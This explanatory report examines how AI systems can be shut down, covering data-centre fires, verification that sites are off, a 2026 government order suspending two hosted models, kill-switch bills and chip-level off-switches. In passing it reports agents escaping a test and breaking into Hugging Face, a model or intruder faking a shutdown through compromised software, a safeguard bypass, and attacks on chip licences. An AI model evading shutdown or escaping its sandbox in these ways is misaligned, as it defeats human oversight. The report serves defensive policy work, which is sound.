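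Security also hindered firefighters. A manager had refused to let fire inspectors into the server rooms because they were a security zone, Segye Ilbo reports. The acting head of the fire agency told parliament that crews had trouble getting the building's drawings during the fire, according to Asia Business Daily's *Acting Fire Agency Chief* (2025). The data centre also asked firefighters not to spray water on the equipment. People who may have to help shut down a server room need to see it beforehand, even though it is sensible to keep strangers out.

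Most of the government's systems stopped because they had lost cooling. The fire had disrupted the air conditioning, so officials deliberately shut the systems down before they overheated, a vice minister explained in Asia Business Daily's *Proactive Shutdown to Safeguard Information Systems*. The fire damaged an estimated 96 of the 647 systems that the government first counted and spared the other 551, according to Sakshi Post's *South Korea*. Loss of cooling can therefore also stop a site, though slowly and unpredictably. Servers generally switch themselves off when they get too hot, but the heat may already have damaged them.

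The government began restarting the undamaged systems within two days, but it took 95 days to restore everything. The auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won, including costs to society, nearly six times the data centre's own estimate. The damage was this high partly because few systems had a replacement elsewhere. By a later count, only 54 of the site's 709 systems had a disaster-recovery system. Of 690 backup facilities, 237 were in the same room as the originals. An AI service arranged like this would be easy to stop by cutting the power to one building. A commercial developer is more likely to spread its model over several sites to avoid an outage like Daejeon's.

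### Disconnection from outside the fence

In Strasbourg, the grid company cut the grid supply to OVH's site by remotely opening a breaker outside it. This kind of stop doesn't require anyone to get past a guard or find the right cabinet, and nothing inside the data centre can block it, including a model that has taken over the site's computers. The grid company took 58 minutes from the first alert, but it spent part of that time establishing that the closer switches were unusable. With an agreed procedure and a way to verify the caller, it could probably act within minutes.

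However, the remote cut worked in Strasbourg only because OVH's staff had already disabled the backup supply, or the generators would have started. Someone who wants to stop a model has to disable the backup supply as well, because the data centre can keep running on its generators. A grid operator trying to prevent a blackout doesn't need to do this, because the data centre stops drawing power from the grid either way.

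Backup power also protects against misuse of the remote breaker. If an intruder gets into the grid company's control system and disconnects a data centre, the data centre's customers may never notice. If the remote cut also disabled the generators, both the grid company and an intruder could shut down the site.

One way to do this would be to send a second signal that keeps the generators from starting. The receiver would have to be on the site, where the operator maintains it and could disconnect it, so an inspector would need to seal it and test it regularly. The signal should be a stop signal, so that the generators can start unless they receive it. If they could start only while receiving a permission signal, a storm that brought down both the power line and the communications line would shut down the data centre. A stop signal avoids this, but an attacker could block it by cutting the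 communications line.

Cutting off many sites at once would create a problem for the grid, where supply and demand have to match from second to second. Disconnecting ten data centres of 200 megawatts each would remove 2,000 megawatts of demand, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, and power stations would have to reduce their output quickly to keep the frequency and voltage within limits. The grid would lose the same demand if the data centres switched to their own generators. Shutting down a whole region's data centres would therefore be safer in stages, though some of them would run longer.

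### Checking that a site is off

An outsider, such as a regulator or a foreign government, may need to confirm that an operator has shut a site down and kept it off. The simplest evidence is how much electricity the site uses. If its demand falls from 100 megawatts to the two that power the lights, pumps and security systems, most of the computing must have stopped, unless the site is generating its own electricity. A meter on the grid connection doesn't measure what the generators produce, so the inspector also needs meters on the generators, or at least records of fuel deliveries.

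Small groups of chips are harder to rule out. A hundred one-kilowatt accelerators need 150 kilowatts, including the rest of the servers and the cooling. That is 7.5% of the remaining two megawatts, and an operator could pass it off as heating on a cold day. The inspector could catch this by requiring the operator to lock off the supply to the halls and put the lights and pumps on a separate circuit with its own meter.

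Thermal imaging gives similar evidence from a distance, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A camera on an aircraft or satellite can show whether a site's cooling equipment is warm. But an operator might carry the heat away in underground pipes, and the heat doesn't show whether the computers are running AI or processing bank transactions. Thermal images are therefore better for deciding where to send inspectors than for proving that a site is off.

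The same difficulty arises on the ground when AI chips share a building with other computers. The operator can always attribute any large power draw after a shutdown to the other computers, whereas in a building used only for AI it would be suspicious.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes an adversary with the resources of a major state and doubts that secret sites can be found from outside. It suggests that intelligence agencies could analyse the power grid, but considers it too easy to hide AI chips among other computers or to build a data centre in secret. Searching might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. The paper mainly recommends tracking the chips from the factory onwards and keeping a register of their locations. It also suggests moving them into a small number of data centres to make monitoring simpler.

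Tracking the chips matters even when a site clearly has no power, because the operator may have moved them and be running them elsewhere. Under the paper's scheme, inspectors visit each declared site and check a random sample of the chips that should be there. Between visits, security cameras and perimeter controls would make it hard to remove chips unnoticed.

Checking a modest random sample of chips is much more likely to reveal a large removal than a small one. If a site has declared 10,000 chips and secretly moved 100 of them, an inspector who checks 300 positions at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one gap. If the operator has moved only ten chips, the chance falls to about 26%. Cameras and access logs are therefore most useful against small removals.

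Electronic evidence from the chips is less help, because a chip without power can't send any. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposed making entire data centres verifiable by outsiders. Some chips can already provide attestation, a cryptographically signed statement that the chip is genuine and has the latest security updates. A related technology, confidential computing, can prove what code is running in a protected part of the chip. Aarne would extend these tools to the whole site and combine them with verifiable entry controls and tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access.

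Attestation is suited to proving what a site is running, for example that a model has certain safeguards, without revealing the model's weights. If the signed statements stop, the chips may be off, but someone may also have unplugged the network cable or moved the chips to another building. Most of the evidence that the chips are off therefore has to come from cameras showing that the breakers are padlocked and entry records showing that nobody has gone in. When the power returns, attestation can help confirm that the same chips are still there.

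Much of this technology exists only in separate pieces. Aarne says that joining them will take more research and precise standards, and that governments can't require such checks or write them into an agreement without those standards.

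## Government orders to shut down hosted models

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence before any foreign national could use two of its hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded that evening by using software to remove access to both models for all customers worldwide, and restored access on 1 July. Lawmakers in Washington and London want governments to have an explicit power to order such shutdowns. Their proposals differ on whether data centres would have to install anything to make a shutdown possible.

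### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June, three days before the order. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 identified software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

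The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

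Anthropic ended access to the models for everyone, although Lutnick had not ordered it to and Americans could lawfully have kept using them. It did so because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An operator can withdraw a model only from groups that its software can tell apart. An account might record an email address, a payment card and a country, but none of these shows whether an engineer in Chicago is French or American.

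| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 21:21 | Anthropic receives the order |
| 13 June, 00:50 | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 13 June, 03:04 | Notion, which makes workplace software, announces that it has disabled Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
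| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

Anthropic's suspension notice, copied in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), appeared about three and a half hours after the order. The notice shows only when Anthropic announced the suspension, so the models may have stopped earlier. Anthropic also had to ask Amazon Web Services, a cloud company that offers Anthropic's models to customers, to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026) records that Notion acted about two hours after Anthropic's notice.

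Ending the suspension took longer. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that in his second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex. Fable 5 remained restricted until four days later, when he announced the withdrawal of the original controls in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but also refuses more harmless coding requests.

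Whether the danger justified the order is still in dispute. Anthropic found that several older, less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company was defending its own product, but its findings cannot be compared with the government's security concern because the government's letter gave no details of it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, told Congress in July that the government had evaluated the risk itself, S&P Global (2026) reports. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision, and said that this kind of letter did not require such a review.

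The legal basis is uncertain too. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated remote use of a model as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the cloud is not an export if the customer receives no code or technology. Congress is considering a separate bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have that power. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada has asked a court to cancel the order. A congressional letter to Lutnick, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), called the order a significant new application of export law.

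Anthropic accepts a government power to block unsafe models, but wants it to rest on a statute, follow a transparent process and rely on technical evidence.

### How an operator withdraws a hosted model

Anthropic's statements describe removing access, with no mention of switching off hardware. In general, an operator can withdraw a hosted model in these steps:

1. It marks the model as unavailable at the gateway, the servers that check each request and pass it on. New requests for the model then receive an error message or go to a different model.
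2. It asks every cloud company that offers the model to do the same, because each has its own gateway.
3. It lets the answers in progress finish, or cuts them off.
4. It stops the inference programs. This clears the weights from the accelerators' memory and frees the chips for another model.
5. It removes the permissions that would let staff or automated systems load the weights again.

The first two steps stop customers from using the model, but the operator's staff and agents may still reach it by another route. If the danger is a research agent inside the company, only stopping the inference programs or blocking the agent's access will help. An operator that follows just the first two steps could announce that a model is unavailable while the model is still running.

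None of the steps deletes the stored weights, so the operator can reverse them quickly. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the day after the government lifted the controls, and was to re-enable it on the other companies' cloud platforms separately.

The software method is also selective. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, which would have been hard to do by cutting power if they ran on the same servers. Notion could therefore keep customers' custom agents running by moving them from Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A dangerous agent could have kept running in the same way.

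### If the serving software is compromised

Every step of a software shutdown depends on a program that carries out the operator's command. Suppose an intruder, or the model itself, has taken control of the gateway and the monitoring system. The operator sends the command to disable the model and sees requests fall to zero on the screen, but the inference programs are still answering requests that arrive by another route.

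The operator then needs a measurement that does not come from the compromised software. Power meters can provide one, since accelerators draw much more electricity when working than when idle. For example, 50 hypothetical racks that each draw 30 kilowatts when busy and 10 when idle should drop from 1,500 kilowatts in total to 500 after a shutdown. If the meters still show 1,500, the chips are still computing. The meters help only if their readings travel over a separate network or someone reads them on site.

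If the software controls no longer work, technicians can still stop the model physically. They might start by unplugging the network cables of the affected racks. This prevents the model from acting on outside systems and an intruder from copying the weights out of the building through those cables. The servers' memory remains intact, so investigators can examine it for traces of the intrusion. Cutting the power erases those traces, but it also stops any computation still running. If the danger is urgent, stopping the computation matters more than keeping the evidence.

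An operator has to decide long before an emergency how to arrange its models across racks, and that decision determines how many other models stop when one is physically shut down. Consider a company that runs five models on 1,000 racks. If its software spreads each model across all the racks, the only way to stop one model physically is to stop all five. If each model has its own 200 racks, technicians can disconnect one model and leave the other four running. But a busy model then can't use the others' idle racks, so the company has to buy more equipment or accept slower answers at peak times.

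Separate racks also make the cut easier to prepare. The operator can label the racks' breakers and network cables in advance, and technicians can practise on them while the other models keep serving customers.

### Cutting off an agent

An organisation that runs an AI agent on someone else's hosted model can't switch the model off, but it can stop its own agent. On 20 August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice recommending that organisations be able to halt agents immediately, including by restricting their network access and communications with the model's infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

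An agent may keep working on files it already has after losing network access, and any script it has already started will keep running after the agent loses access to the model. An operator who isn't sure what the agent is doing should therefore cut off both, then stop the agent's program and any tasks it has started.

The NCSC also recommends keeping the agent's program, its supporting systems and the inference service separate where possible, which makes it easier to cut one connection without disabling everything else. For higher-risk uses, it recommends running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach, and blocking network connections unless someone has allowed them. The NCSC warns that agents may find flaws in these controls and escape.

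If an agent has leaked a password or access key to an outside service, whoever has it can still use it after the agent is shut down. The NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity and, where possible, credentials that expire quickly. These work like a dead man's switch, because a stolen copy soon becomes useless once the operator stops renewing the credentials, even if the operator doesn't know the copy exists.

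All this works only if somebody notices the problem. The NCSC wants named people to be responsible for agents and to monitor higher-risk activity in real time. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, it also wants organisations to make it easy for outsiders to identify whose agent is contacting them, because the victim of an intrusion may notice it before the agent's owner does. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, warned after several incidents that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough". In July 2026, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source of the attack on Hugging Face about a week after it ended, too late for a switch to stop it.

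### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give the US government a shutdown power specific to AI. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It was in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January, Broadband Breakfast reports.

The text of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company that meets all of these conditions:

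- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
- It makes the system available to others through a hosted service or a similar connection.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The bill exempts organisations that run such systems or offer them to others only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and then every year, so the thresholds could change.

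Under the bill's hosting condition, a developer that only publishes its model's weights for download would not be covered, however powerful the model. A company that runs somebody else's model as a paid service could be covered if it earns enough. Because the revenue condition is based on the previous calendar year, a new company could release a dangerous model in February and have no duties until the following January, even if it earned billions in the meantime.

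A covered company would need the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end all users' access;
- suspend access for particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

The bill doesn't explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference, and doesn't prescribe a physical device. A company could probably comply using only its serving software. The department could require more in the detailed rules, such as a way to disconnect servers that works without the gateway. It would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version.

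The government could issue an order to a company only after a "covered incident". An incident is covered if a system interferes with a lawful shutdown, hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage also counts. The government could therefore sometimes act before anyone is hurt.

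On the facts Anthropic has described, the bill might not have allowed the June order. The Amazon researchers got past a safeguard, but nobody has reported that the model resisted a shutdown or caused serious damage. A government lawyer could argue that a model helping with forbidden work is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, but that reading would stretch the definition to cover almost any successful misuse.

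It is also unclear whether the bill would apply to an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The bill only covers incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test, as Broadband Breakfast points out. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exception ended when the agents broke out. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", and one of the models involved was not available to the public. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the exception ends once a system reaches a computer that its owner has not offered for testing.

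After receiving an order, a company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify compliance by audit, remote data, on-site inspection or another forensic method. An inspection could include the power meters and network cables, which would be useful if the company's software were compromised. But the bill lets the government choose the method, so officials could accept records produced by that software.

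The fines would be up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the rules on emergency orders. Their effect would depend on the company's size. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day, so even the smaller fine could exceed its daily AI revenue. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, and the larger fine would be about 15% of that. Such a company might prefer to pay the fine for a few days rather than comply, though the government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

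A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force during that time, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. A mistaken shutdown could therefore last a week before the department had to respond. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

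### The British amendment

A group of British members of Parliament (MPs) proposed putting the switch in the data centre itself, through an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for important computer networks. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted the amendment, and eleven other MPs supported it, including Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. The House of Commons had not considered it by 3 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026).

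The amendment, NC12, would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of the AI systems it provides. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in an important network, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. Such risks include large-scale disruption to essential services and severe harm to human life.

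Unlike the American bill, the amendment deals with how a shutdown would work in practice. The regulations would have to cover four matters for data centres that train or run AI:

- the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown;
- a secure channel for the minister's instructions;
- regular emergency exercises;
- a review before the data centre restarts.

The text leaves the choice of equipment to the regulations, which could require, for example, a remote breaker for each hall or a network switch that the AI company's software cannot control. The secure channel would help staff tell a genuine order from a hoax. Exercises would reveal problems like those at Strasbourg, where the controls were too close to the fire, and Daejeon, where the manual was on one official's computer.

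Failure to comply with these requirements would be a crime. If the minister reasonably believed that someone was committing or about to commit this crime, officials accompanied by qualified electricians could close the premises and turn systems off themselves. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel or change the measures. The court could also order compensation, which the American bill does not mention. The minister would have to report any shutdown direction to Parliament within seven days.

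The amendment applies only to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. An agent that a company uses only for its own research might not be covered, even if it escaped and attacked a hospital. A British minister would also struggle to close a data centre abroad, although many people in Britain use models that run in other countries.

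The bill also leaves out data centres that are too small to serve hundreds of millions of people but could easily run a dangerous agent. It covers sites with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or at least 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for its own needs. Each accelerator, with its share of the server, uses about 1.5 kilowatts, so a site just below the lower threshold could hold more than 600 accelerators. If a copy of a large model needs eight, that site could run about 80 copies, and a private site just below the higher threshold could run about 800.

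### A duty on the cloud company

In 2024, California's legislature tried a third arrangement in SB 1047, a bill that would have made both the developer and its computing supplier responsible for a shutdown. Developers of the most expensive models would have needed the ability to shut them down fully. If a customer rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator of the large computing cluster would have needed the ability to promptly shut down the resources that customer was using to train or run models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

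The duty on the supplier would have helped when the developer refused to act or had lost control of its own software. A cloud company can switch off the machines it rents out whatever the customer's programs are doing, once someone tells it which ones to stop. But the arrangement gives no independent check where the developer owns the data centre, because the developer is then also the supplier.

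| Measure | Who would carry out the shutdown | What they would need | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export order | The developer and the cloud companies offering its models | Nothing new; they withdrew access in software | Withdrawn on 30 June 2026 |
| H.R. 9917 | The company offering the hosted model | Four technical capabilities, but no prescribed device | In committee on 26 November 2026 |
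| NC12 | The data centre operator, or officials if it does not comply | Shutdown equipment, a secure channel and exercises | Not yet considered on 3 June 2026 |
| SB 1047 | The developer and the operator of the computing cluster | The ability to shut down the model and the customer's computing resources | Vetoed in September 2024 |

### Objections and answers

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that a government could use such a power in time. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls it "very unlikely" that the American bill would immediately solve cyber intrusions. An order takes time to write and deliver, and an agent can do a lot of damage in an hour. The agent may also run on several companies' computers in several countries, and the department would have to find and contact each company.

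The June suspension supports part of this objection. A cooperative company took hours to announce that it had withdrawn a model it controlled, while some cyberattacks finish in minutes. But hours are fast enough for other dangers, such as customers misusing a model day after day. A government order is therefore better suited to preventing a second incident than to interrupting the first. To interrupt an incident in progress, the company needs staff who can stop the system without waiting for the government's permission.

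According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu says that AI companies have no legal duty to maintain a way of shutting their systems down, even as those systems start to carry out financial transactions and control transport. Moran argues that people should remain able to control the technology they build. The June case suggests that at least one large company already had that ability. For such a company, the bill would mainly add a clear legal process and a duty to keep the controls working. It might make more difference at a company that had never tested a shutdown.

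Thierer also expects companies to treat the government's requirements as enough and stop competing on safety. This is a risk if the rules only require a company to declare that it has a switch. Requiring regular tests with a measured result, such as the number of minutes until inference stops, would still give companies a reason to do better. The British amendment requires exercises, but the American bill does not.

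The bill had already been written when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The sponsor's copy is date-stamped 13 July, eight days earlier. Nairametrics reports that Lieu also cited Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a reason for introducing the bill. The date and Lieu's explanation cast some doubt on concerns, described in Reason, that the bill is a hasty reaction to a single incident, though the disclosure probably helped it get attention.

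A shutdown can also harm people who depend on the model. Axios reports that the June suspension weakened the cyber defences of allies around the world. Notion had a replacement available because the order covered only two of Anthropic's models. If an order covered all of a company's models, its customers would need a replacement from another supplier, and would have to test it beforehand. The American bill would have the department consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems. But it would not require a hospital or a power company to arrange a backup, and the AI developer may not know which of its customers need one.

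The switch could attract attackers, who could shut down a model used by millions by stealing an administrator's password or sending a convincing fake order. Under the American bill, the government would send orders to the company instead of controlling the switch directly, so staff could check an order before acting on it. They could call the department back on a number agreed in advance, though this would delay the shutdown by a few minutes in a real emergency.

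Governments can also misuse the power. Thierer thinks it is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve the problem. The bill would restrain the government more than export law did in June, because the department would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, limit its order to what the incident required and report to Congress. But the bill would not repeal the powers the Commerce Department claimed, so a government that found the new procedure inconvenient could try to use export controls again. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

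## Off-switches built into AI chips

A shutdown order works only if the company that receives it still has the chips. Chips can be stolen, resold, or smuggled to a country where inspectors cannot go. Researchers have therefore proposed putting an off-switch inside the chip, so that it travels with the hardware.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why chips are easier to control than the data and algorithms that AI developers also need. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but only one party can use a chip at a time, and a handful of companies design and make the advanced ones. The paper describes offline licensing, a system of usage licences for chips, which governments or AI developers could adopt if the risks became serious enough. So far, the designs exist only on paper and in circuit tests.

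### Thousands of small locks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, through each accelerator. Each block performs a simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as part of an addition or the routing of data to the left or right. It performs the operation only while it has permission, which it gets like this:

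1. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to an authoriser, such as a regulator or a group of countries.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence for each nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance, a counter stored in the block.
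5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working.

The allowance starts at zero every time the chip is switched on. Each licence is valid for only one nonce, so the owner can't reuse an old licence.

This is a dead man's switch. Petrie chose it because a stop signal can't reliably reach a chip that is offline, shielded from radio signals and in an unknown place. The large number of blocks makes the switch hard to defeat. If even a small part of the chip adds incorrectly or misroutes data, the whole computation goes wrong, so an attacker has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the operations they perform.

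The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for each whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 accelerator. The design work would cost more than the space, because engineers would have to fit the blocks into a crowded layout, and a flaw could stop the chip for honest users.

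A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a repeat is extremely unlikely. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches an already licensed one at about 10⁻²⁵, assuming 36 trillion earlier licences. That count is ten times too high for the paper's own figures, though the chance is negligible with either number. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, using two licences per block per day for five years, would use 3.65 trillion licences. The paper's total would be about right for 10,000 blocks per chip.

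Sending the nonces out could be a bigger practical problem. Petrie estimates that each chip would send about 10 kilobytes each time, and warns that operators of data centres with no outside network connection may fear that secrets could leak out with the nonces. At 16 bytes per nonce, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have to send 160 kilobytes.

### How fast a withheld licence works

The authoriser can stop a chip without anyone on site by withholding its next licence, but the chip can keep working until its current licence runs out. If each licence covers 24 hours of work at full speed and the authoriser decides six hours after a renewal to stop the chip, it can run for another 18 hours.

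The delay could be longer, because the allowance is measured in operations, not hours. A chip running at a quarter of its full speed would take 72 hours to use up the same allowance. An authoriser that issued several licences in advance would also have to wait for all of them to run out. A trustworthy clock inside each block could set a firm deadline, but the clock would also need protection.

Cutting the power makes the licence much more effective, because the allowance returns to zero when the chip restarts.

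| Action | When the chip stops | Can the owner restart it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power, but keep issuing licences | At once | Yes, with a new licence |
| Withhold licences, but leave the power on | When the allowance runs out | No |
| Cut the power and withhold licences | At once | No |

If the licence is withheld, restoring power is not enough to restart the chip. The owner could still move the stored weights to chips that don't need a licence, including every accelerator in use today. Petrie notes that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that replacing installed hardware takes even longer.

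The reset is especially useful against theft and smuggling. Nobody can move an accelerator to another country without unplugging it, so it would arrive with no allowance. But a random nonce doesn't identify the chip that produced it, so a dishonest customer might request licences for its own chips and use them on smuggled ones. The authoriser would need separate evidence of where each licence is used.

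The reset also slows recovery from ordinary power failures. A hall of 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 100 million signatures before every chip could work again. If the authoriser could produce 10,000 signatures a second, a hypothetical rate, the last chip would restart almost three hours after the power returned.

### Firmware and an outside monitor

Petrie had earlier proposed an off-switch that would run in firmware, the low-level software built into a device, and use security hardware that chips already have. He considers it the quickest way to introduce a hardware-backed off-switch. However, a sophisticated physical attack on a single point might defeat it, which is why the later design has thousands of blocks.

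*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes a trusted monitor outside the chip that watches for trouble and sends a 64-byte command. A small module on the chip checks the command with a stored secret key, then disables the processor or slows it down. The module also keeps a counter so that nobody can record a genuine command and resend it. It reads the command from the chip's memory traffic, at a point hidden from the operating system and the model, and has no software interface through which they could switch it off.

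Forzani tested the module in a hardware description language, which engineers use to simulate a circuit before manufacturing it. The tests covered two graphics processor designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, both far simpler than a commercial accelerator. The module accepted genuine commands, rejected repeated ones and switched the processor's state as intended. Checking a command took about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly one microsecond at 1.5 gigahertz. The cryptographic part would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

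The thesis also describes an attempt to hide the command in ordinary-looking sentences, which a language model has to process before the command can be recovered. This could make it harder for a misbehaving model to recognise and block the command. The method did not hide the command well enough, because a statistical test of how predictable the wording is could pick out the sentences, and the decoding program behaved differently from a normal model run.

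| | Petrie's firmware design | Petrie's security blocks | Forzani's module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Security hardware already on chips | Thousands of new circuits | One small new circuit |
| What stops the chip | No valid licence | An allowance of zero | A command from the monitor |
| If messages stop arriving | The chip eventually stops | The chip eventually stops | The chip keeps running |
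| Progress | Proposal | Design on paper | Tested on two simple GPU designs, not manufactured |

A command from the monitor stops a chip much faster than withholding its licence does, but it works only if the monitor detects the problem and the command reaches the chip. Someone who wanted to keep using a stolen chip could disconnect the monitor. A chip could combine the two methods, with a command to stop it quickly and a licence that would still run out if the command never arrived.

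### Protecting the switch from the chip's owner

A licensed chip has to resist its owner as well as outsiders, and the owner may have a laboratory and years to work on it. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. A state that could work openly, and may have helped to make the chips, would be harder to stop. Neither would gain much from unlocking a single chip, so the defence only has to make each chip expensive to unlock.

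| Kind of attack | Main defence in Petrie's design |
|---|---|
| Reusing an old licence | A new nonce for each licence |
| Using parts of the chip that no block controls | An audit of the layout before manufacture |
| Disturbing the circuit so that a check gives the wrong result | Many separate blocks, checks at random times, and detectors that reset the allowance |
| Physically altering the circuit | Security circuits placed right beside the circuits they control |
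| Extracting secrets from the chip | No secret on the chip, only a public key |
| Hiding a flaw in the chip during design or manufacture | Audits, and close inspection of a sample of finished chips |
| Breaking the cryptography | Several kinds of block that use different methods |

If an attacker has a 99.9% chance of defeating any one block without damaging the chip, and the attempts are independent, the chance of defeating all 10,000 is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. This calculation does not hold if all the blocks share a flaw, because an attack that worked on one would work on the rest.

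This is why Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block on the same chip. Some could replace random numbers with a permanent counter, and others could use secret keys in case quantum computers eventually break the public-key method. Another kind would need no cryptography. It would store 10,000 secret bits, and each licence would have to include 50 of them, chosen at random. After about 100 licences, an attacker who had recorded them all would know at most half the bits and would still have to guess about 25 for a new licence. At one guess per second, trying every combination would take about a year.

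Manufacturers can also protect the package around the chip. FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for equipment that handles cryptographic keys, has four levels. In outline, they require this physical protection:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering, or locks that are hard to pick |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, with circuits that erase the keys if someone opens a cover |
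| 4 | A protective envelope that detects entry from any side and erases the keys, plus protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

Companies already sell signing machines certified to the higher levels. Enclosing an accelerator in the same way would be harder, since an H100 can give off 700 watts of heat and needs fast connections to neighbouring chips. Tamper sensors need a battery to work while the chip is in storage or transit. If the battery dies, the sensors may stop working, or the device may erase its keys and leave an honest owner with a useless chip.

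Erasing a secret key doesn't always make a chip safer. It locks a chip that needs the key to accept a licence. In a design like Forzani's, the chip needs the key to recognise a stop command, so erasing it would disable the off-switch and leave the processor running. The tamper circuit would also have to shut down the processor. Petrie's main type of block has no secret to erase, and the tamper circuit can set the allowance to zero.

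Another defence is component pairing, in which the manufacturer cryptographically ties a chip to its circuit board or to other parts of the server. The chip will not work without the paired parts, so a thief would have to take the whole assembly. However, a technician who replaces a broken board needs permission from the manufacturer or the authoriser to pair the new one.

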